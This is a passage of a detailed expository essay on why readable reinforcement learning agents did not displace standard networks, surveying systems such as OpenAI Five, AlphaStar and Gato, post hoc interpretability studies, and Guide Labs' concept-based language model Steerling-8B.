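Users can replace the network in any of these libraries. In Stable-Baselines3, a user can supply a custom network that turns the observation into a list of numbers, and the library does the rest. The attention layer tested by Nikulin and colleagues would work in such a network, because it takes only the current screens as input.

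DeepMind's attention agent would not fit so easily. Its queries come from the recurrent layer at the top, so information has to flow back from the part that chooses actions to the part that reads the screen. i-DQN needs a new output layer, extra losses and a second network. Program search replaces the learning algorithm as well as the network. An engineer who tried any of these would have had to change code that can normally be left alone, then work out whether a poor score came from the design or from a mistake in the changes.

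A wrapper or surrogate avoids all of this work because it needs only a trained agent and a record of its behavior. This is probably one reason so much recent research explains standard networks, although the survey's counts show that surrogates never took over entirely.

The original code was of limited help. Tang and colleagues released theirs with the paper, and the code for Borzillo and colleagues' prototype agent is also public, but Lovering had to try to rebuild DeepMind's agent. Published code can stop working as the libraries it depends on change, and it is unclear whether anyone still maintains the code for the early proposals, whereas an engineer who adopts a library default has other people to fix it.

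PPO's rise shows that a new method can displace an old one without a large gain in score if it saves its users work. When OpenAI released PPO in 2017, the company said that it performed about as well as the best existing methods or better, and was much simpler to implement and tune. PPO had already become OpenAI's default for these reasons. Most readable designs required more work for a similar score, such as a hand-written sketch, an object extractor or a second round of training.

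### What reviewers asked for

Researchers may have avoided readable designs because the field rewarded other things. Tjoa and Guan give first-hand evidence of this, writing that they reorganised their paper because "reviewers tend to focus on standard RL practice" rather than on its main proposal, readable design.

Their method goes further than most, since a person sets the network's weights by hand and gives every unit a meaning. In their simplest example, a robot fish sees three squares, and a square holds 0.5 if it contains food and 0 if it doesn't. The "food here" unit multiplies the nearest square by 1 and the other two by 0, then subtracts 0.5 to get x. Its activation is ε/(x² + ε), where ε is a small constant. If the nearest square contains food, x is 0 and the activation is 1. Otherwise, x is −0.5 and the activation is close to 0. Other units combine "food here" with the fish's energy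 to determine whether it eats or moves.

The hand-set network keeps the fish alive before any training, but the fish tends to move rather than eat when its energy is around half. Ordinary training then adjusts the weights, and the fish learns to eat whenever food is available and keeps a higher average energy. The same approach was about 90% accurate on a task in which a robot crosses a simulated landscape.

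Still, reviewers had reasonable grounds for asking about standard practice. Tjoa and Guan say there is no baseline for their kind of interpretability and that comparing performance would distract from it. A reviewer who accepted both points would have had few ways to judge the method. Someone who doubts that hand-set weights could work for a game like Breakout needs a test, and scores were the test everyone already had.

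However, the NeurIPS reviewers of Mott and colleagues' paper on DeepMind's attention agent valued its interpretability. One called this the paper's most important aspect. Another approved of leaving the detailed learning curves to the appendix, because performance on each task was secondary to the analysis of attention. The meta-review, which sums up the reviewers' opinions, recommended acceptance and noted that they had appreciated that analysis. So a paper on an interpretable agent could get into a leading conference in 2019 even if the agent didn't beat the standard network on every task.

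One of these reviewers did have a single concern about the idea itself, that the contribution seemed "a bit incremental". A design that already works needs years of small improvements before it is as dependable as DQN's network. If reviewers mark down such incremental work, a researcher gains more by inventing a new readable agent than by improving an old one. That incentive could explain why the 54 works in Saulières' table are so scattered, although real uncertainty about which form is best could explain it equally well.

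In *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (2022), Birhane and colleagues examined 100 highly cited papers from two leading machine learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. Half were from 2008 and 2009, and half from 2018 and 2019. They read the papers line by line and recorded which qualities each paper presented as strengths. The most common were performance, generalisation, quantitative evidence, efficiency, building on past work and novelty. Only 15% of the papers connected their project to a need in society, and 1% discussed possible harms.

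Interpretability is not among those six leading values, which fits the idea that researchers gained more from improving scores. But the study covers machine learning as a whole, and its papers were chosen because they were highly cited. It therefore cannot show whether a paper on a readable agent would have been cited more if the field had held other values. The designers of readable agents also claimed several of the strengths that the highly cited papers emphasised. Tang and colleagues stressed small size and generalisation, and Verma and colleagues reported transfer to new tracks. When Rajabpour and colleagues retested the transfer claim, much of the advantage disappeared, which would have mattered even in a field that cared more about interpretability.

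### The hardware lottery

Sara Hooker's essay *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) suggests that a good idea can also lose to one that better suits the available hardware and software. The title is her term for cases where a research idea wins for that reason and not because it is better. Neural networks are one of her examples. The main ideas behind convolutional networks existed by the end of the 1980s, but the networks became dominant only after researchers began running them on graphics processors, chips built to do many simple calculations at once.

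Hardware fit does not explain the fate of readable agents, because the designs that suit graphics processors did not do best. Attention maps and comparisons with prototypes consist largely of multiplying and adding lists of numbers, which these chips do very well, and gradient descent can train both. Yet neither kind of agent displaced the standard network. i-DQN trained more slowly than Double DQN, but because of its extra losses, not its memory. Attention later became the core of the transformer, without the narrow bottleneck.

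Poor hardware support was not a serious handicap for the proto-object agent at its size, though it could become one for an agent that had to process detailed camera images. The proto-object agent ran on an ordinary processor because finding connected areas of colour did not suit a graphics processor. It still trained 2.6 times faster than the patch agent, which did use a graphics processor, because it had much less to calculate.

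The hypothesis fits program search best, especially if the lottery includes software, as Hooker intends. Standard libraries calculate gradients automatically, but a search over programs can't use those gradients. Verma and colleagues had to generate candidate programs and test them by driving laps, which is slow and gains little from a chip designed for large multiplications. This kind of search might be more practical now if decades of investment had gone into different tools.

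Better tools would not have removed all of the difficulty, because a small change to a program can completely change what it does, whatever hardware it runs on. Standard hardware has recently begun to help with the search for programs. The winning program in Rajabpour and colleagues' maze experiment came from a language model, which is a very large neural network.

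## What leading reinforcement learning systems adopted

The best-known agents used large general-purpose networks, which their builders justified by playing strength, simplicity or ability to scale. Several used attention, which some researchers had promoted partly because it could make agents interpretable, but none used it as a narrow bottleneck on the information the agent could act on.

### Five systems and their networks

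OpenAI Five beat the world champions in April 2019 at Dota 2, a game in which two teams of five heroes try to destroy each other's base. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes a policy with about 159 million weights, 84% of them in a single LSTM layer. DeepMind's AlphaStar plays the strategy game StarCraft II. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues) reports that AlphaStar rated above 99.8% of ranked human players.

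Later systems use one network for many tasks. Gato, which Reed, Żołna and colleagues (2022) presented in *A Generalist Agent*, plays Atari games, captions images and stacks blocks with a real robot arm. *RoboCat* (2023) describes a similar network that controls several kinds of robot. *From Multimodal LLMs to Generalist Embodied Agents* (2024) starts with a language model that also accepts images, then adapts it to robots, games and software interfaces.

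| System | Network that chooses the actions | Reasons its builders give |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Five | One LSTM layer of 4,096 units, with smaller layers around it | Early tests and the project's history |
| AlphaStar | Transformer over the game's units, then a deep LSTM | Coping with the game's complexity |
| Gato | Transformer with 24 layers and 1.2 billion weights | Simplicity and scalability |
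| RoboCat | Large transformer | Handling robots with different sensors and controls |
| Generalist Embodied Agent | Pretrained multimodal language model | One agent for many kinds of task |

Readability is not among these reasons, but the choices don't show that a readable network would have played worse. Berner and colleagues write that each experiment was too large and expensive to investigate every detail, so they settled many details, including some large ones, for historical reasons or after preliminary tests.

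OpenAI Five avoided the main obstacle to symbolic agents, which is turning a screen into objects. At each step, the agent receives about 16,000 values directly from the game, such as each unit's health and position. Its developers wanted to study strategy instead of vision, and rendering every frame would have multiplied the computation required. Even with these meaningful inputs, they used an opaque LSTM. A short program would have struggled with the rest of the task, since a game lasts about 20,000 steps and a hero has 8,000 to 80,000 available actions at a typical step.

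OpenAI Five contained some readable rules. Hand-written scripts decided which items to buy and which abilities to improve, and a state machine controlled the courier that delivers items. Berner and colleagues kept these scripts mostly for historical reasons. During the project they moved other decisions from scripts to the network, because they thought this raised the level the agent could eventually reach. They stopped when the agent was already superhuman, since each change took engineering work and risked making training unstable.

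### Reading predictions from OpenAI Five

The builders still wanted to know what their agent intended, such as whether a hero hitting a tower was trying to destroy it or just doing whatever damage it could in the next few seconds. They attached small networks that predicted later events from the LSTM's state, including which team would win and whether a hero would soon help destroy a particular building.

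These additions barely affected the agent's training, because the win predictor sent only a very weak training signal back to the LSTM and the other predictors sent none.

In the first game of the final, two heroes attacked a tower, and the predicted probability that they would help destroy it rose, then fell back to zero when human players chased them away. This is consistent with the agent changing its plan, but a predictor could also produce the same pattern by learning that retreating heroes rarely destroy towers, whether or not the agent has a plan. Berner and colleagues report no experiment in which they edited the LSTM's state to see whether the heroes' behaviour changed.

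The predictions were useful even though they did not make the main network any more readable. The builders predicted the chance of winning for all 4,900,896 possible pairings of teams from the 17 available heroes, then used the results to pick heroes before a match. Another predictor estimated how rich each hero would be at the end of the game, and the shopping script used this estimate to decide who should buy items for the team.

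### From relational attention to AlphaStar

AlphaStar partly adopted a design whose inventors had presented it as interpretable. In *Relational Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zambaldi, Raposo and colleagues (2018) tried to improve efficiency, generalisation and interpretability by having an agent compare the objects in a scene with one another.

The agent's convolutional layers turn the image into a grid, and the agent treats each cell as an entity with a position. It then applies self-attention, softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V, where Q, K and V contain the entities' queries, keys and values, and d is the dimension of each key. Every entity gets its own output, so the attention does not create a bottleneck as it does in DeepMind's later attention agent.

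The test environment, Box-World, is a room of 12 × 12 pixels. The agent picks up coloured keys and uses them to open boxes with matching locks, most of which contain further keys, until it reaches a gem. Each key works once, and opening a wrong box makes the level unsolvable. The relational agent solved more than 98% of levels, while control agents with extra convolutional layers in place of attention solved less than 75%. Training levels required opening at most four boxes. On levels that required six, eight or ten, the relational agent still solved more than 88%, while the control agent solved 5% of those that required six and none of the longer ones.

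In one of the attention maps, each key attended mostly to the locks it could open. A key and its lock have the same colour, so the map might have shown only that the colours matched. Zambaldi and colleagues therefore replaced the colours with arbitrary codes, and keys still attended to the right locks. They did not alter the attention weights to see whether the agent would then open a different box. The maps are good evidence that the network had learned which keys fit which locks, but weaker evidence about how it chose its route.

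The advantage was smaller in seven StarCraft II mini-games. The relational agent scored 736 against the control agent's 602 in one combat game, but their scores were close in the others. The control agent scored higher at collecting minerals and gas, 5,055 to 4,906, despite the paper's claim that the relational agent did at least as well in every game.

Zambaldi and colleagues showed no attention maps for StarCraft, where a person would have had much more to read. Each attention map has 4,096 weights because the network compares 64 cells with one another, and the largest version they tried has 15 of these maps for every decision.

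Vinyals and Babuschkin worked on both the relational deep reinforcement learning agent and AlphaStar. DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaStar* (2019), describes applying a transformer to the game's units, "similar to relational deep reinforcement learning". AlphaStar's design was easier to interpret in one respect. Its entities are game units with listed attributes instead of grid cells, so a map of its attention could have linked one specific unit to another.

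By then, however, researchers no longer cited readability as a reason for using attention. Vinyals and colleagues present attention as one of several general-purpose components for handling the game's complexity, alongside the LSTM and a pointer network that selects units. They compared versions of the architecture by how often each beat the game's built-in "Elite" bot. DeepMind's published match display shows the network's input and activations, some candidate actions and the predicted outcome, much like the predictions from OpenAI Five.

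Reed and colleagues treated attention similarly in Gato. They drew attention maps after training to get "a qualitative sense" of which parts of an image the network attends to, and concluded that attention follows the objects that matter to the task. The maps come from selected parts of the first of 24 layers. In that layer, a bright patch on the map still corresponds closely to one part of the image, because the network has processed each patch separately up to that point. But 23 more layers follow, and the researchers did not test whether changing the bright patches changed the agent's actions.

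### When pretraining fixes the architecture

"A Generalist Agent", the paper that introduced Gato, gives a different reason to avoid specialised designs: using one network for everything reduces the need to hand-craft a policy for each kind of task. It cites Sutton's essay in support. Gato's builders converted text, pictures, joint movements and button presses into a single stream of tokens, the small units that a language model reads and writes. They then used supervised learning to train Gato to predict the actions in recordings of other agents, most of which had each been trained on one task by reinforcement learning.

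This generality lowered some scores. Gato matched or beat the average human on 23 of 51 Atari games, while a network of the same design trained only on Atari beat the average human on 44. The agents that supplied Gato's Atari training data also outperformed it. Reed and colleagues accepted the lower scores because they wanted one agent for hundreds of tasks and expected larger versions to do better. They had some evidence for this, since performance rose steadily as the network grew from 79 million to 364 million to 1.18 billion weights. Builders will therefore sometimes accept lower scores in return for something they want, and they might have done so for a readable agent if its explanations had been valuable enough.

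After 2022, the main focus of reinforcement learning moved from games to language models. Developers first pretrain a transformer to predict the next token in a huge collection of text, then apply reinforcement learning, with the text so far as the state and the next token as the action. The reward may come from a rating of the answer or a check that a mathematical result is correct. Developers usually begin the reinforcement learning stage with an existing network, so the main architectural decision has already been made.

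Agents built from language models also get a head start from pretraining. *From Multimodal LLMs to Generalist Embodied Agents* reports that its agent succeeded 83% of the time at a simulated task, moving a robot to an object and picking it up, in scenes it had not seen. The agent also beat a policy trained by reinforcement learning with access to the simulator's exact state. An engineer who wants that head start can choose which pretrained model to use, but has much less freedom to choose its internal structure.

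OpenAI Five's history shows why adding a bottleneck later would be difficult. Its builders changed the network or the game more than twenty times during ten months of training, using methods they call surgery. They could add a unit without changing the agent's behaviour by setting its outgoing weights to zero, so that it had no effect on later layers until training changed those weights. They had no equivalent way to remove most parts. When some inputs became obsolete, they kept them and set them to constant values.

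An attention bottleneck removes routes through which information can flow, so adding one to a trained network would probably damage its skills until further training restored them. Starting again also takes a lot of time and computing. Berner and colleagues spent two months retraining their agent from scratch with the final design, although this used only about a fifth of the original computing and the new agent won over 98% of games against the old one. For a language model, the natural time to choose a readable architecture is before pretraining, and the companies that pretrain it make that choice.

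### Blinding an agent to buzzsaws

Meanwhile, other researchers made progress in understanding fairly ordinary agents after training. *Understanding RL Vision* (Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) studied an agent that plays CoinRun, a game where a character runs and jumps past enemies and buzzsaws to reach a coin. The game generates a new layout for each level, so the agent can't rely on memorising a route.

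The researchers calculated how much each activation in a hidden layer contributed to the agent's predicted chance of success. They then grouped activations that tended to contribute together and looked at the parts of the screen that triggered each group most strongly. Some groups responded to coins, some to buzzsaws and some to enemies moving left.

To test these labels, they edited the network. Each group corresponds to a direction in the layer's activations, and the edit removes the activations' component along that direction before they reach the next layer. For example, if a layer outputs (2, 5, 1) and the buzzsaw direction is (0, 1, 0), the next layer receives (2, 0, 1). If the buzzsaw label is right, the agent should start running into buzzsaws and otherwise play as before.

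The table gives the share of 10,000 levels that each agent failed because of each hazard.

| Agent | Buzzsaws | Enemies moving left | Enemies moving right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% |
| Buzzsaw direction removed | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% |
| Left-moving enemy direction removed | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% |

Both edits had the predicted effect. The second also increased collisions with enemies moving right, perhaps because enemies can turn around. But the edited agent could still detect buzzsaws to some extent. When the researchers made buzzsaws invisible to the original agent, it failed 32.20% of levels because of them, far more than the edited agent did. The network must have had other ways of detecting buzzsaws that the analysis missed.

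Hilton and colleagues had simplified the IMPALA network to make it easier to interpret, so their success wasn't purely post hoc. They removed its residual connections and used only five convolutional layers, which concentrated the object-detecting features in one layer. They aimed to avoid a noticeable loss of performance, although the smaller network seemed to need larger training batches to match the usual results. Small changes like these require much less engineering work than building a new kind of agent.

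Hilton and colleagues also suggest that more varied training may make networks easier to interpret. Two researchers rated features from agents trained on 100 levels and judged between 4% and 53% of them interpretable, depending on the rater and the agent. For agents trained on 100,000 levels, the range was 70% to 96%. The ratings were subjective and the raters could sometimes guess which agent they were rating, so Hilton and colleagues call the idea "highly unproven". If it is right, the move towards broader training would make post hoc analysis more promising.

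### Plans inside a Sokoban agent

The most detailed analyses of a trained agent are of one that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player cannot pull a box, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. The agent, called DRC, has three recurrent layers that it runs three times before each move. It learned by trial and error, and its designers did not give it a planning procedure.

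Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, found plans in the agent's activations and confirmed by intervention that these plans affect its actions. The agent forms them through a process that resembles searching forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets at the same time.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, tested the same idea on harder levels. They trained probes, simple linear models that read a particular fact from a network's activations. One probe predicted which way a box would move from each square, with over 90% accuracy up to 50 steps ahead. A probe can pick up information the network never uses, so they also edited the activations to make the probe predict a different direction.

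If h is the list of activations and p is the probe's list of weights, the probe's score for a direction is h · p. To raise it to a target α, the researchers made the smallest change that would do so:

h′ = h + p × max(0, α − h · p) / ‖p‖²

For example, with h = (3, 1), p = (1, 2) and α = 30, the score starts at 5. The formula adds (25/5)p = 5p to h, which gives h′ = (8, 11), and the new score is 8 + 22 = 30.

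After such edits, the agent moved the box in the chosen direction 49.3% of the time on average. The researchers suspected that it resisted pushes that would obviously ruin the level, so they also counted how often at least one of the three alternative directions worked, which was 82.5% of the time. Similar edits to a probe for the player's own movements worked only 7.1% of the time on average. That probe also predicted future moves fairly well, so the two probes would have looked much more alike without the interventions.

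A year later, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) showed that much of the plan is readable without probes. Each of the network's 96 channels is a grid with the same layout as the board. In a channel for "right", a high number on a square means that a box or the player will move right from there. The paper identified 59 channels that store such paths. Erasing what these channels carried over from the previous step reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%. The number of channels does not explain the difference, because erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels still reduced the share by 41.3%.

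They also traced how the network extends a path one square at a time and cuts it back when it meets an obstacle. The agent had trained only on 10 × 10 boards, but the researchers got it to solve a 40 × 40 level by making the weights that extend paths 1.4 times larger. They describe their account as partial and could not find a clear meaning for 21 of the channels. It is also uncertain whether the agent compares several plans before choosing one. The 2024 study concluded, with low confidence, that it does not.

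These interventions are stronger evidence about an agent's reasoning than the published tests of DeepMind's attention maps. Sokoban is a favourable case, though, because each square of the board is a single pixel and the network's memory preserves the board's layout. Although the network has only 1.29 million weights, understanding it took several research projects and manual inspection of every channel. This work came too late to explain why standard networks became the default, but it gives researchers less reason to replace them now.

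### Controllers for physical equipment

Some prominent controllers for physical machines also came from deep reinforcement learning, although the case for readable policies should be stronger when mistakes can damage equipment. In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022) trained a controller for all the magnetic coils that shape the hot plasma in an experimental fusion device. In *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023) describe Swift, a drone that won races against three human champions. These teams evidently did not need short rules or programs to control real hardware.

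Industrial control suits readable policies better than Atari does. Its inputs are usually named measurements, and engineers already rely on simple controllers such as PID controllers, which Verma and colleagues also used in their racing programs. Many decisions are also slow enough for a person to review.

Xiong, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Optimizing Heterogeneous Energy Storage Systems*, designed a policy for a solar plant with a battery and a hydrogen store. The policy sets how much energy to store or sell each hour, taking into account electricity prices and wear on the equipment. They argue that opaque decisions limit the practical use of reinforcement learning in energy storage, and that explanations produced after a decision don't help operators understand how the agent makes it.

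Like PW-Net, the policy from Xiong and colleagues builds on an already trained agent and compares the current situation with prototypes defined by people. An operator could see that the plant is charging its battery because the hour resembles a typical one with low prices and strong sunshine. Xiong and colleagues report that the method compared well with black-box models in four simulated cases. The operator would still need evidence that the policy works with real equipment and market prices.

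## Language models built to be interpretable

Several research groups have tried to build transparency into language models before pretraining. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) sorts these designs into five families, some of which overlap. A design qualifies only if its interpretable parts help produce the output, so that changing them changes what the model writes.

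| Family | What a person should be able to read | Example | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional transparency | Simple functions that combine in a visible way | Additive models | Less expressive and slower to train |
| Concept alignment | Units that stand for named concepts | Concept bottlenecks | May need labels and limit what the model can represent |
| Representational decomposability | Separate parts of the internal state with separate meanings | Backpack models | Hard to enforce without many labels |
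| Explicit modularisation | Which module handled each input | Mixtures of experts | Choosing modules complicates training |
| Latent sparsity induction | A few active connections for each task | Weight-sparse transformers | Harder to train |

Mixtures of experts are already common in large models because they save computation. Their routers usually learn to spread work evenly among the modules rather than assign each module a recognisable subject. Developers adopted the structure without the part that would have made it interpretable, as they did with attention in game-playing agents.

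Two earlier attempts were Anthropic's SoLU (2022) and Backpack models (2023). SoLU changed the function inside each neuron so that more neurons would each respond to a single recognisable thing. A Backpack model stores several lists of numbers for each word, one per sense, and predicts text from a weighted sum of them. An engineer can edit one sense of a word with little effect on the rest of the model, but a sum of fixed senses may be too simple when the meanings of words affect one another.

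The original concept bottleneck guarantees that a prediction depends only on named concepts. Those concepts might be enough to classify a film review, but they leave out much of what a language model needs to predict every word in all kinds of text. Later designs therefore add a side channel for everything else. CB-LLM, a 2025 design, trains its side channel to contain no information about the named concepts. Gao and colleagues describe side channels as giving up part of the guarantee to gain capability.

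### How Steerling-8B produces a word

In February 2026, the San Francisco start-up Guide Labs released Steerling-8B, a much larger model of this kind with about eight billion weights. Guide Labs' release post, *Steerling-8B* (2026), presents it as the first model whose every token people can trace to the prompt, to understandable concepts and to the training data. Most language models write one token after another, but Steerling-8B fills in masked tokens within blocks of 64, in any order.

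The model's concepts come from labels on its training text. Guide Labs split 6.6 million documents into 44 million short chunks and had another language model write tags for each chunk. Guide Labs then grouped similar tags and merged near-duplicates, which left about 33,700 concepts. A smaller model then labelled around 11 billion chunks of training text.

To predict a token, Steerling-8B goes through these steps:

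1. An ordinary transformer with 32 layers reads the text and produces a hidden state h, a list of 4,096 numbers.
2. A small network uses h to give each known concept an activation between 0 and 1. Every concept also has an embedding, a list of 4,096 numbers. The model multiplies each embedding by its activation and adds up the results to get k.
3. A second network does the same for 101,196 unknown concepts, which have no names because the model finds them during training. Their sum is u.
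4. The residual is whatever remains, ε = h − k − u.
5. The output layer takes k + u + ε and calculates a score for every possible token. A higher score makes a token more likely.

The output layer only multiplies and adds, so each token's score is exactly the sum of the contributions from the concepts and the residual. *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) gives one concept's contribution as w(v · W), where w is the concept's activation, v is its embedding and W is the output layer's weights for the token.

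Training adds three losses to the usual one for predicting text. The concept loss compares the activations of the known concepts with the labels. A label covers a whole chunk, so the concept only has to be active somewhere in it. If its activations at three tokens are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, the model's estimate that the chunk contains the concept is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.1, or about 0.93. The reconstruction loss trains the unknown concepts to account for what the labels leave out, and the independence loss discourages them from repeating information in the known ones.

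### A worked example

Suppose a model is completing "The nurse gave him a", and its hidden state has only two numbers, (3, 2). The candidate next words are "dose", with output weights (2, 1), and "discount", with output weights (1, 2). The known concept "medicine" has embedding (2, 0) and activation 0.9. One unknown concept has embedding (1, 2) and activation 0.5.

| Part | Its share of the hidden state | Contribution to "dose" | Contribution to "discount" |
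|---|---|---|---|
| "Medicine" | (1.8, 0) | 3.6 | 1.8 |
| Unknown concept | (0.5, 1) | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| Residual | (0.7, 1) | 2.4 | 2.7 |
| Total | (3, 2) | 8.0 | 7.0 |

If these were the only two tokens, "dose" would have a probability of 73%. Setting "medicine" alone to zero would reduce the scores to 4.4 for "dose" and 5.2 for "discount", making "discount" the more likely word at 69%. The main attraction of the design is that anyone can calculate this effect in advance from the table.

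### A bottleneck with a bypass

The three parts always add up to the original hidden state, because the residual is defined as whatever the concepts don't account for. In ordinary use, the output layer therefore receives exactly what it would without the concept module. The module divides the information into labelled parts but doesn't limit it, so it isn't a bottleneck the way DeepMind's attention sum is.

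It also means that exact contributions are not evidence of good concepts. If someone replaced the embedding of "medicine" with random numbers, the residual would change to make up the difference, and the contributions would still add up. Whether the parts mean anything depends on training. To increase the model's use of its concepts, Guide Labs randomly drops parts of the residual during training, 10% at first and 30% later.

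Guide Labs tested a true bottleneck by training a model of about 1.5 billion weights without the residual. Its score on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings for short passages, levelled off at around 31%, compared with 36% for the version with the residual. Guessing gives 25%, so the model lost nearly half of its gain over chance without the residual. The company kept the residual partly because it did not know how this loss in accuracy would grow in larger models.

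This result is hard to reconcile with the company's December 2025 account. Ismail and colleagues described a module with no residual and reported that accuracy was almost the same with and without it. Either they simplified the description or the two set-ups differed in some other way.

### Does the cost stay fixed?

Guide Labs' scaling study therefore measures how much performance a model loses when the module is added with its bypass, not when everything is forced through concepts. Guide Labs trained ordinary next-token models and diffusion models, each with and without the module. At each of several compute budgets, it trained models of different sizes to find the lowest achievable loss, then fitted a power law relating loss to compute.

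| Type of model | Exponent without the module | Exponent with the module |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token | −0.060 | −0.070 |
| Diffusion | −0.053 | −0.072 |

Guide Labs concludes that the module adds a small, fixed offset rather than a growing penalty. The results count against a growing penalty within the range tested. But a fixed offset would leave the exponents unchanged, and they are more negative with the module, so loss falls faster. Taken literally, the exponents imply that the interpretable models would eventually overtake the standard ones.

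More likely, the module handicaps very small models, as Guide Labs also says. The module's concept library is the same size in every model, so it accounts for about 89% of the weights in the smallest one but only 4% in Steerling-8B. This handicap shrinks as models grow, which makes the curve look steeper than it is and could also hide a small penalty that grows with scale.

The comparison's target compute budgets range from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3.09 × 10²⁰ operations, a factor of about 50, although Guide Labs refers to three orders of magnitude. The budgets for models with and without the module overlap only between 10¹⁹ and 10²⁰, a factor of ten.

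Steerling-8B used about 250 times as much compute as the largest of these budgets. Extending the simple curve to that scale predicted a loss of 2.25, but the actual loss was 2.72. A more flexible curve that levels off at a minimum loss predicted 2.61. So progress slowed well before 8 billion weights. Guide Labs did not train a standard model of that size on the same data to see whether its progress would have slowed as much.

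### Benchmarks against open models

Guide Labs instead compared Steerling-8B with six open models of similar size that were trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute. It reports that Steerling-8B came within about 10% of their average performance. Steerling-8B averages 51.6 on the seven tests, and the six models average 57.8.

The last column below leaves out GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems.

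| Model | Average of seven tests | Average without GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 52.9 |
| LLaMA 2 7B | 48.2 | 54.0 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 54.6 |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 60.0 | 61.9 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | 62.8 |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 60.4 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 67.3 |

Steerling-8B's lead over LLaMA 2 and DeepSeek comes entirely from GSM8K, where its score rose from 14.0% after its main training to 44.4% after a second stage with extra mathematics and code. The lead is therefore probably due more to the choice of training data than to the architecture. Steerling-8B's deficit against the stronger models may likewise come from its smaller training budget, so the table can't isolate the effect of the interpretable design on performance.

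The six comparison models date from 2023 to early 2025, and current frontier models are far more capable than any of them. Frontier models can now do research-level mathematics, while Steerling-8B fails more than half of the school-level problems in GSM8K. Its results show that a model with a concept module can reach a useful level of ability, but not how much ability a frontier model would lose by including one.

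### How much of a prediction has a name?

In the final model, the known and unknown concepts together account for 87.6% of the size of the contributions to each prediction, and the residual accounts for the rest. The release post also reports that removing the residual after training had only a small effect on several benchmarks. These results suggest the trained model relies mainly on its concepts, though it might not have learned as well without the residual during training.

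The 87.6% figure combines named and unnamed concepts. For each token, the final model uses at most 32 named concepts and 128 unnamed ones, so a full explanation can include four times as many unnamed concepts as named ones.

The measure also ignores whether contributions are positive or negative. Suppose the known concepts add 5 to a token's score, the unknown concepts subtract 5, and the residual adds 1. The measure would attribute 10 of 11 points, or 91%, to the concepts, even though they cancel out and the score equals the residual.

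People can name some unknown concepts by looking at when they are active. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) lists examples such as British spelling, the word "you" in six languages and broken text encoding. But researchers already do this kind of post hoc naming on ordinary networks. The advantage of Steerling-8B is that anyone who names a concept also knows its exact effect on the output layer.

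### What people were asked to judge

Guide Labs tested whether people could understand its concept library. Nine people saw lists of words that were unusually common in text with a particular label, and tried to name the concept behind each list. They gave 303 responses across 100 concepts, judging the list recognisable as a concept in 55% of them, borderline in 27% and incoherent in 17%.

Eight people then rated how well different names fitted the word lists for 34 of the concepts, without knowing where the names came from. The library's names averaged 3.98 out of 5, and names written by other participants averaged 3.50. Names of related but incorrect concepts averaged 2.72 or 2.08, depending on how Guide Labs chose them.

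This is good evidence that the library contains sensible names for patterns in text, but not that the model uses the concepts as their names suggest, because the word lists came from the labelled training text and participants never saw the model's activations. Guide Labs also did not ask participants to predict what the model would write or to find a fault in it. The tests of concept displays in self-driving cars came closer to doing this.

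To check the model itself, Guide Labs had another language model rate how well each concept's name matched the tokens that the concept's embedding promotes most. The average rating was 3.77 out of 5. But the rating model had also written the tags and the concept names, so its ratings might reflect the same mistakes.

Labels on individual chunks are less reliable than the library's names. The judge gave the labels that the smaller model had assigned to new text an average rating of 2.94 out of 5, where 2 means that a concept is only weakly present and 3 that it is moderately present. The release post reports that Steerling-8B detects known concepts with an AUC (a ranking measure) of 96.2%, but this measures how well the model reproduces such labels, including the doubtful ones.

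### Pushing a concept and watching the text

A concept's name should also let people predict what happens when they change the concept. Guide Labs tried subtracting a concept about academic and commercial publishing. As intended, this made words such as "ISBN" less likely, but it also made unrelated words such as "problem" and "breakpoints" more likely, because the concept's embedding had been suppressing them. Nobody could have guessed that from the concept's name. The company now removes only the part of a concept that promotes words.

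In a broader test, Guide Labs steered the model towards 72 randomly chosen concepts as it generated text. A language model scored the text from 0 to 2 on how strongly it expressed the target concept and on its quality.

| Method | Concept | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.03 | 1.11 |
| Describing the concept in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 |
| Steering, after the main training | 1.07 | 0.97 |
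| Steering, after the second stage of training | 1.25 | 1.06 |

Steering expressed the concepts more strongly than prompting did, but produced worse text. After the main training, many of the less common concepts also stayed inactive however strongly Guide Labs steered the model toward them. The company traced both problems to the lack of steering during training, and added short periods of it to the second stage.

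The contribution formula predicts the immediate effect of changing a concept at the output layer. But steering acts on the transformer's layers as well as on the final sum, and later layers can respond to changes in earlier ones. The formula doesn't predict how those changes will affect a whole passage, and the model had to learn to respond well to them.

### Correct labels on an opaque calculation

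A post on the discussion site GreaterWrong, also titled *Steerling-8B*, raises the more basic objection that training a model to match concept labels could make it appear interpretable even if the named concepts had no effect on its decisions.

Guide Labs' design answers the literal version of this objection, because each concept's contribution is part of the sum that determines the next token. The company treats the accuracy of a concept's name as a separate question from this causal guarantee. If a concept called "sports" also contained hidden information about gender, its calculated effect would be correct but its name would be incomplete, a problem researchers call concept leakage.

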